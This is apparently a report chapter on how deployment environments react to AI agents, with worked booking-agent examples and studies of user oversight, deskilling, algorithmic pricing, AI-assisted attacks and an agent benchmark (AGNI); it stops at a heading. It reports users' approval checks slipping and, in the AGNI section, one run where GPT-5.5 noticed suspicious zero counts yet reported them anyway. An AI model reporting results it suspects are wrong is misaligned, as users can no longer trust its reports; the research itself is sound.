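An agent acts over many steps, and the parties around it may have goals of their own. Trivedi and colleagues extend the theory to this case. They find that mainstream research assumes an environment that is independent of the system, unchanged since training, and without strategic players. The usual mathematical model of an agent, the Markov decision process, includes all three assumptions. Its central part is a transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the booking agent, the state includes the free tables, the action might be a request for half past seven, and the rule gives the chance of a confirmation. The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, π, and P is the same for every policy.

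After release, the rule becomes P_π, which depends on the policy. The same request for the same free table may now lead to a deposit form, because restaurants have noticed how often the agent cancels. Trivedi and colleagues define the gap between tested and deployed performance as

Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

where J is the expected total reward, under the historical rule in the first term and under P_π in the second. They then argue that pushing the first term up can push the second down. Their proof requires that:

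- other parties respond to the agent in whatever way serves them best;
- their responses vary smoothly with the agent's behaviour;
- a change that improves the test score would also improve deployed performance if nobody responded;
- the responses harm the agent.

The rest of the argument uses the chain rule from calculus. Let θ now stand for how aggressively the agent exploits patterns in past data. A small increase in θ is assumed to improve deployed performance directly. It also affects performance indirectly, through the responses of other parties. To find this indirect effect, we multiply how much each party changes its behaviour by how much that change affects the agent, then add up the results. The sum is assumed to be negative. If the responses are large enough, the indirect effect outweighs the direct one, and deployed performance falls while the test score rises. Trivedi and colleagues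 call this the self-undermining property.

### A booking agent that grabs tables

Suppose θ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how aggressively the booking agent reserves tables that its users may not need. In the sandbox, where no restaurant reacts, the agent's monthly payoff is 10θ. In deployment, restaurants respond with deposits and shorter holding times, and the monthly payoff is 10θ − 8rθ², where r is the fraction of their full response that has taken place. All the figures are invented.

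With the full response (r = 1), raising θ from 0.625 to 1 increases the sandbox payoff from 6.25 to 10 but cuts the deployed payoff from 3.125 to 2. The restaurants' measures reduce the agent's payoff by 8θ for each unit of θ, so by the chain rule, a small increase in aggression has two effects on the deployed payoff. At θ = 1, it would add 10 − 8 = 2 per unit if the restaurants' measures stayed fixed, but the restaurants would strengthen them, which would subtract 8. At θ = 0.5, the gain is 6 and the loss is only 4, so more aggression still raises the deployed payoff. The two effects balance at θ = 0.625. Self-undermining therefore occurs only above that point, and a developer increasing θ below it would see test scores and deployed results improve together.

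We now assume the response builds up gradually, with r = 1 − exp(−t/6) after t months, the same pace of about 15% a month as in the earlier illustration.

| Months since release | Payoff at θ = 0.625 | Payoff at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.77 | 8.77 |
| 6 | 4.27 | 4.94 |
| 12 | 3.55 | 3.08 |
| Full response | 3.125 | 2 |

Which agent is better in deployment depends on the period over which they are compared. The aggressive agent earns more per month for nearly nine months, so a one-month live trial would favour it, as the sandbox does. It also earns more over the first year, averaging 5.46 a month against 4.48, and its total falls behind only after about 26 months. A company that plans to leave the market within a year might reasonably prefer it, although whoever came next would then have to deal with the deposits.

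The sandbox result also stays valid for less time when the agent is aggressive. If the company can accept a payoff one point below the sandbox figure, the result lasts about ten weeks for the cautious agent and 24 days for the aggressive one. The environment's drift rate now depends on the agent as well as the restaurants, so an evaluator can't look it up before choosing which agent to test.

### How far the argument reaches

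The proposition in Trivedi and colleagues is sound as a conditional, but its conclusion depends on responses being both harmful and large. Some responses help the system. For example, restaurants that like an agent's customers might release more tables to it or offer it a programming interface, so it would do better in deployment than in the sandbox. If responses are harmful but small, the gap between sandbox and deployment performance exists but may not matter. Trivedi and colleagues grant this for weakly capable systems but expect the gap to widen as systems become more capable, because deeper exploitation gives others more reason to adapt. That is plausible, but the proof doesn't establish how large the response to any particular system will be. Estimating its size requires field evidence, and they cite studies of people, institutions and algorithms adapting to deployed systems.

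Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that, under induced change, "test performance does not predict deployment performance". Their definitions do not support this, because they count even a slight shift in the transition rule as induced change. The gap is also only a difference between two numbers. If every agent lost exactly 3 points on release, the gap would be large, but the test would still rank all the agents correctly.

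The booking example illustrates the same point. If S is the sandbox payoff, the deployed payoff is S − 0.08rS². Anyone who knows r can therefore calculate the deployed payoff exactly from S, even where the two move in opposite directions. The example does support the weaker claim that a test without adaptive parties is insufficient, because an evaluator also needs the size of the response, which the sandbox doesn't provide.

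### Tipping into a worse pattern

The proposition covers responses that change smoothly, but Trivedi and colleagues also describe a more abrupt danger. Groups often have several equilibria, some much worse than others. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing alone. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the group ends up there. Releasing a capable system can move a group from one basin into another.

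Suppose that diners in a city usually book one table each. They hoard tables, by holding several bookings, only if they see that more than 30% of other diners did so the week before, because they fear finding everything full. The city therefore has two stable patterns, one in which no one hoards and one in which everyone does. Now suppose a booking agent starts to hoard by default. If 10% of diners use it, the other 90% carry on as before, and withdrawing the agent restores the old pattern. If 35% use it, everyone else starts hoarding within a week. Withdrawing the agent then changes nothing, because its former users see the other 65% of diners hoarding and keep making several bookings themselves.

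Trivedi and colleagues measure this risk as the group's welfare in the old equilibrium minus its welfare in the new one. If 95 of every 100 tables fill under the old pattern and 70 under the new, the loss is 25 tables per 100. This can happen without the agent malfunctioning or disobeying anyone. Trivedi and colleagues add that habits, infrastructure and network effects can make the worse pattern hard or impossible to leave.

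Evidence from below the threshold looks entirely reassuring to an evaluator. Hoarding by others does not appear in a sandbox with one agent or in a pilot that covers 10% of the city. The pilot's result is correct at that scale, but extending it to 35% would be a mistake, and more data at 10% could not reveal it.

### Can developers model the response?

One objection is that other people's reactions can be predicted too. Developers could build the restaurants' response into the sandbox, and a sufficiently capable AI system might anticipate it without this help. Trivedi and colleagues give three replies, based on novelty, reflexivity and complexity.

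Past data cannot include reactions to a system nobody has yet used at scale. This familiar problem of novelty seems to be the strongest of the replies. An evaluator can study how restaurants responded to earlier booking services, but must extrapolate from those services to the new agent.

Reflexivity means that a prediction can change what people do. If restaurants learn that a company expects them to demand deposits, they may choose a different defence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose that a restaurant would be 90% full with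 no forecast, and that each percentage point of predicted fullness lowers actual fullness by half a point. A published forecast of 90% would leave the restaurant 45% full, but a forecast of 60% would be correct.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, strengthens the case against Morgenstern by proving that accurate prediction of social events is always possible and computationally efficient, no matter how the predictions influence the data. He also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Prediction therefore remains possible in principle despite reflexivity, but the forecaster has to know the response to the forecasts or learn it by publishing them and watching what happens, and nobody can observe that response before release.

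One objection to modelling these responses is that people, institutions and algorithms can behave in too many possible combinations. Researchers usually avoid the problem by treating the other parties as a fixed part of the environment, which is the assumption they were trying to drop. Parties who model one another also create a regress (the restaurant's guess about the agent's guess about the restaurant), which any practical model has to cut off somewhere. But an evaluator may not need a model of every restaurant. The distribution D(θ) summarises everyone's responses without explaining their reasons, and for some purposes the average size of the deposit is enough. Even this summary is hard to estimate. According to *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), every method then available for finding an optimal model needed strong assumptions about how people respond.

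Taken together, the replies show that a modelled response is a hypothesis to check after release, but not that modelling is useless. An evaluator who runs the booking agent against weak, moderate and severe deposit policies learns more than one who assumes no deposits, even if none of the three turns out to be right. Trivedi and colleagues object separately that even a system that predicted everyone correctly would lack the legitimacy to settle outcomes on their behalf. That objection concerns how society should use such systems and does not affect whether a test result holds.

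### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the booking example, the company notices the problem because payoffs fall, but other responses hide it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions look wrong. Acting on a bad prediction can also make it look right.

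*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that rations ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds it from patients whose chance of survival a model predicts to be below 10%, including those with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. More of these patients die without the treatment. ECMO may meanwhile improve enough to save many of them, but the hospital can't find out because none of them receive it.

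*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) mathematically characterises a set of models whose deployment harms a group of patients even though the models still rank patients correctly by risk (good discrimination).

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Two groups of equal size receive a treatment, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B survive. A model predicts exactly these rates. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half, and here it is 0.65. The hospital then reserves the treatment for group A, and survival in group B drops to 5%. Discrimination rises to 0.81, so the model appears to have improved, although 25 more of every 100 patients in group B die.

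Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would show that something had happened, since the model still predicts 30% for group B. But if the hospital responded by retraining on the new records, the new model would predict 5%, match the data perfectly and appear to justify withholding the treatment. Perdomo and colleagues would call that model stable. The 2023 preprint of the paper by van Amsterdam and colleagues also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because its use can't have changed the distribution of outcomes. This result runs against normal practice, since it means that continued accuracy is poor evidence of benefit.

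Even a prediction that doesn't change the outcome can prevent people from learning. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die. If the patient would have died anyway, the prediction has done no harm. But the record would look the same if treatment could have saved the patient.

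A booking agent could produce a minor version of this if it stopped trying restaurants where several bookings had failed. Its success rate would go up, but if one of those restaurants fixed its booking page the following week, the agent's logs would never show it.

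## How fast do the parts of a deployment environment change?

The examples so far used invented rates, with a booking site altering 2% of its interfaces a month and restaurants making 15% of their remaining adjustment a month. Researchers have measured real rates for some parts of a deployment environment, often in fields such as medicine, retail and finance, which adopted automation before booking agents arrived.

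A change's delay is the time between its cause, such as the release of a system, and the change itself. Its size is how much the environment differs once the change is complete. Studies often measure one well and miss the other, because a three-month trial can't detect a response that begins in the twelfth month. The last column of this table mainly rates the evidence for the time-scale.

| Part of the environment | Typical time-scale | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
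|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Days to weeks | Counts of security patches, dates of product changes | Good for how often software changes, poor for how often this affects an agent |
| Websites | Years for pages to vanish, unknown for forms and buttons | A survey of old web pages | Weak |
| User habits | Within one session to several months, depending on use | Usage records and an experiment, all from one company | Moderate |
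| User skills | Within three months, if skills decline at all | Small hospital studies that disagree | Weak |
| Hiring | Probably within a few years of cheap AI writing | Records from online job platforms | Good for size, weak for delay |
| Retail prices | About a year | Price records from German petrol stations | Moderate |
| Investors | Several years | Stock returns before and after publication of 97 predictors | Good for size in the United States, weak for delay |
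| Other AI systems | Length of software tasks doubles in about 3.6 months | Standard tests of public models | Good for the rate, weaker for levels and other kinds of task |
| Attackers | About three months from official warning to reported rise | Statements from a national agency | Weak |
| Organisations and laws | Days for a company's terms, years for a statute | Public dates, no systematic study | Weak |

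### Software and websites

In November 2026, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). That is more than thirty a day for the core of one operating system. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, so the spread of AI systems is making the software they run on change faster.

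Counting patches overstates the change that a booking agent would notice, because a patch is meant to fix a security flaw without altering what ordinary users see. Pew Research Center (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, found that 38% of web pages sampled from 2013 were gone by October 2023, as were 8% of pages sampled from 2023. Counting vanished pages understates the change, because it misses redesigns that move the reservation button but leave the page in place.

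Bounding an evaluation's period of validity requires knowing what share of website interfaces change in a month. Nobody seems to have published this figure for ordinary commercial websites.

### How people supervise an agent

The best data on user habits come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

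A sandbox whose simulated user approves every step resembles a beginner's session. How soon a user's real sessions stop resembling it depends more on how often they use the program than on how much time passes. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in mid-February, so the heaviest users completed 750 sessions in at most five months, or about five a day. At one session a day, that would take about two years.

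Those heavy users are also a selected group. People who disliked the agent stopped early and appear only at the beginning of the curve, so part of the rise may come from their leaving. Some heavy users may also have eventually changed a default setting they never wanted.

The same data show how an average can hide a change. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn (a stretch of uninterrupted work by the agent) stayed at around 45 seconds, while turn length at the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests better models were not the only cause. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users worked differently.

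Attention can slip within one sitting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company used this experiment to justify a product change. If manual approval catches so few dangerous commands, users who stop doing it lose less protection than the change in habit suggests. The product change took a week. Anthropic announced on 7 August that an automated check would replace most of the prompts in new sessions on several plans from 14 August, so users' habits, built up over months, no longer described how those sessions ran.

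People also get better at using a system. Anthropic's Economic Index report on learning curves (2026) compared users of its Claude chatbot who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after further adjustment for model, country and type of use. Practice may explain the gap, but early adopters may also have been more skilled to begin with, and the data leave out anyone who signed up early and gave up.

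User requests also change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over those seven months, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, so a benchmark of bug fixes became less representative of the work. The estimated market value of the average session rose by 27%. New models, new users and new habits all contributed to these changes, but their effects can't be separated using the session records.

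### Skills that people may lose

An evaluator may count on a human to catch the system's mistakes or take over when it fails. Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiology department where this safeguard fails because senior doctors lose practice and junior doctors learn only with AI annotations. The closest field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

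In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the examinations were spread evenly, the average one in the second period took place only six weeks after the doctors began using AI.

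That would be a very fast loss of skill, which is one reason to look for other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The patient mix is a particular concern because some patients now had AI-assisted examinations, and those still examined without AI may have differed from earlier patients. When the study appeared, Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the doctors may also have been more tired, because the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods.

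*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such decline. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a simpler measure that needs no laboratory result.

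| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the confidence interval for the odds ratio of detection in the last phase compared with the first runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, a loss nearly as large as in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors worked unaided on some patients while using AI on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Both results would fit a drop in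 detection that fades after doctors stop using AI. In that case, a hospital that wants to know how its staff would cope with a sudden outage has to test them without the system during a period when they use it every day.

In the Norwegian comparison, the trainees' examinations in the last phase took place on average 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of unaided skill. Three of the seven trainees also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that unaided detection held up, but learning could have hidden a loss there too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better independent work later, though it included only six doctors. None of these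 studies covers the slow half of the radiology scenario, in which a generation never learns to work alone. That would take many years to observe, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Hiring when every applicant has the same tool

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. A randomly chosen group received software that improved the writing in their résumés. Employers hired this group 8% more often than the other jobseekers and showed no sign of being less satisfied with them afterwards. Van Inwegen and colleagues favour the explanation that clear writing makes ability easier to see.

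In that experiment, only some applicants had help, and employers read applications as before. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when a large job platform introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Applicants with access got more callbacks, much as the earlier experiment suggested they would. But the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job advertisement and getting a callback fell by 51%. Employers turned to other evidence, including applicants' work histories.

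In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found a similar change on Freelancer.com, another such market. Before large language models were available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications, but afterwards they were not. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that when written applications carry no information about ability, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

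These last two figures come from a simulation of an extreme case, so they are less certain than the fall in correlation, which Cui and colleagues observed directly. Before-and-after comparisons also don't show how many months employers took to change their minds, so the size of their response is better established than its delay. Still, applicants can't keep an advantage over those who lack the tool once every applicant has it. Any of the 8% that remains would have to come from better matches between workers and jobs.

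### Petrol prices and stock returns

German petrol stations must report price changes to a public authority almost immediately, which makes their pricing unusually easy to study. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a working paper later published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but there was no public list of buyers, so Assad and colleagues inferred when each station adopted it from sudden changes in its behaviour, such as how often it changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, so the paper's estimates rely on whether a station's brand was adopting it widely, which an individual station doesn't decide.

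Adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 9% on average at stations with local competitors and had no effect at stations without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose only when both adopted the algorithms. That increase was 28% and began about a year after both had adopted them. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the algorithms needed to learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable.

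An evaluator would therefore have found no effect on margins if they had given the software to only one station in each pair, or given it to both and stopped after six months. The study's main weakness is that the adoption dates are inferred. Errors in those dates would make the estimated delay less precise, so "about a year" is a rough figure.

Investors test trading strategies on past prices, which can't react either. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 company characteristics that researchers had found to predict stock returns. It measured how much an investor would have earned from each one in three periods: the years covered by the original research, the time between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication.

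Compared with the original data, returns were 26% lower in the gap before publication and 58% lower after it. Readers of the research can't have caused much of the first drop, because the research had not yet been published. That drop is an upper limit on the effect of mistaking chance patterns for real ones in the original research. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern and traded on it. Few studies separate these two effects so clearly. When a live result is disappointing, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the test overstated performance from the start or the environment has responded.

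The gap averaged between four and five years and the final period was far longer, so the study measures the size of the response much better than its delay. Its results may also apply to only one country. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, looked at 241 such patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere could read the same journals, but one plausible reason for the difference is that trading on a published pattern is cheaper and easier in American markets. In that case, the speed of a response depends on whether anyone can profit from responding.

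### Other AI systems

A booking agent competes with other agents, and its rivals and attackers can use newer models than those available when evaluators tested it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks each new model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

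At that rate the horizon grows by nearly 80% in three months and tenfold in a year. This growth rate can't be used directly as the drift rate in the bound, because multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

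METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about four months of progress.

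Even specialists have found the pace hard to predict. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5 hours for its predecessor two and a half months before. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the software forecasts "much too conservative", but warned that the new model's horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

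Software is also a favourable case for rapid AI progress, and there is no comparable doubling time for tasks such as negotiating with a restaurant. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress has recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. It cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

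The number of agents matters separately from their ability. In the earlier example of diners who hoard tables, a city tipped into a worse pattern once somewhere between 10% and 35% of diners used the agent. Consumer agents can approach such shares quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That is under 3% of the two countries' population, but at a constant pace the share would pass 10% in about six months, sooner than many evaluators plan for. However, people who set up accounts may not use the agent regularly, so a company's launch figures are weak evidence about habits.

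### Attackers

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that advanced AI could transform cyberattack and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but on 22 September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November officials still reported that the exploitation of software flaws had not risen to match the number being discovered. Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

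There are two delays in this sequence. Attackers took about three months from the warning to the start of the rise. The public then waited another eight to twelve weeks to hear about it. An evaluator who relied on official statements would have spent most of the autumn assuming that attackers were behaving as before. (The statements of 3 and 24 November may both be accurate, since one concerns the exploitation of newly found flaws and the other concerns attacks that use AI.)

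The attackers used software designed for authorised security tests, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited known kinds of weakness, as the NCSC noted in the title of its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. In its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals, according to the summary of *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

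After a change like this, a sandboxed security test can still be accurate even though the conclusion drawn from it no longer holds. Suppose a test finds that a single attack on the booking agent succeeds one time in a thousand. With 100 independent attempts a month, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. With 1,000 attempts it is 63%, although the success rate per attack hasn't changed. A company therefore most needs to know how much the number of attempts has actually increased, which a phrase like "a marked rise" doesn't specify.

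### Organisations and laws

Trivedi and colleagues argue that developers can update an AI system in days, while people and institutions take weeks, months or years to develop new skills, routines and laws. This ordering is reasonable, but they base it on general social science and don't measure it for any AI system. Researchers have observed one organisational response, employers' turn towards work histories. There seems to be no systematic study of most others, including how long a business takes to rewrite its terms after AI agents start arriving.

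The speed of change varies widely between individual cases. A restaurant can start requiring a deposit overnight. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties due to apply later. Such a law changes the environment in large steps, but legislators publish the text and dates in advance. Evaluators can find a slow change with a known date easier to handle than a fast, unannounced one.

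### When the slower response is the larger one

Slow-changing parts of the environment can need as much watching as fast ones, because their eventual effect may be larger. Suppose the release of the booking agent leads to two changes. Users become careless about checking its work, which eventually adds 1 percentage point to the failure rate and is mostly complete after a month or two. Restaurants also tighten their booking rules, which eventually adds 8 points but takes years. With invented time constants of one month for the users and twelve for the restaurants, and the same gradual curve as before, the failure rate rises as follows.

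| Months since release | Added by users | Added by restaurants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 points | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Both complete | 1.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |

The restaurants react twelve times more slowly than the users, but their full response is eight times as large, so they do as much damage as the users in the first month. A 3-point safety margin runs out after about three and a half months.

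These restaurants begin to respond immediately, so a careful measurement in the first quarter would detect the trend. But the German petrol stations showed no such early change in the year before their margins rose.

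## How much do agents' scores fall when the software around them changes?

The earlier bound depends on sensitivity as well as the drift rate. Researchers measure sensitivity by keeping the task fixed and changing only the software around the agent. Several experiments published in 2026 did this with command lines, websites and the tools that agents call. Agents lost a large share of their successes under some changes and almost none under others.

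### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer's command line. Such an agent's plan usually depends on things the task never mentions, for example that a certain folder accepts new files. A method called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) finds an assumption of this kind and makes it false. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 does the work at each stage:

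1. The model attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. The model reads the runs and lists the assumptions behind them that the instruction does not guarantee.
3. It proposes small changes that would break one assumption. A change can affect what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it may do or how the system responds.
4. It builds the altered environment and writes a new solution. The new solution must pass there and the old one must fail, under the same success criterion as before.
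5. It attempts the altered task eight times with no notice of the change. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds, every successful run shows the agent dealing with the change, and no run cheats.

In one task, the agent must count the log-file lines that contain words such as ERROR. The altered version stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts an extra byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, flagged its zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes and got the right answer. In another, GPT-5.5 also flagged the zeros, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway.

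Singh and colleagues then tested seven models on pairs of original and altered tasks from three sets, with five runs per task. The table shows the success rate on a single attempt before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
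| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |
| Average | 84.1% → 53.4% | 63.6% → 37.6% | 56.2% → 39.8% |

Every model scored lower on the altered tasks than on the originals in every set. The models' ranking also changed. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks and 12 points lower on the altered ones.

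### Noticing a change and dealing with it

For the Endless Terminals tasks, Singh and colleagues wrote a version of the instruction that stated exactly what had changed but not how to handle it. This version recovered 71.7% of the fall in scores on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. A company that passes a supplier's release notes on to its agent might therefore avoid much of the fall, provided the notes mention the change that matters. The remaining loss comes from the difficulty of working in the new conditions even when the agent knows about them.

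Agents with no such notice often saw that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs. But GPT-5.5 found the cause in 78.5% of runs and a working new approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. A judge based on GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, so the exact figures should be treated with caution, though the difference between the two models fits their scores.

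More reasoning reduced the fall in scores for some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini from low to high effort cut its fall from 44.0 points to 32.6, but Kimi-2.6 fell slightly more at high effort (21.0 points) than at low (17.4). A company that tests an agent at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money could misjudge both the agent's score and how much that score falls when the software changes.

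### Why the fall is not a forecast

AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working. The falls in the table therefore apply to tasks that meet a damaging change, and most software updates presumably damage few tasks. If p is the share of tasks that meet such a change, GPT-5.5's expected success on TB-Lite is

(1 − p) × 93.2% + p × 71.7%

If 5% of tasks meet a damaging change, expected success is 92.1%, about one point below the original score. If 30% do, expected success is 86.8%, and the failure rate nearly doubles, from 6.8% to about 13%. A company that could accept failure in 10% of tasks would reach its limit when about 15% of them met a damaging change.

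Nobody seems to have measured p in ordinary use. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate how plausible each change was, and 72% of the changes scored 4 or 5 out of 5, where 4 means a recognisable change in a real deployment. A plausible change can still be rare, so these ratings don't measure p.

AGNI also excludes some severe changes, including updates that make a task impossible, because it drops any change that GPT-5.5 fails to overcome in eight attempts. Each altered task contains only one designed change, while an agent in use for a year may meet several at once. GPT-5.5 could therefore score below 71.7% after a bad update.

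### Websites from different eras

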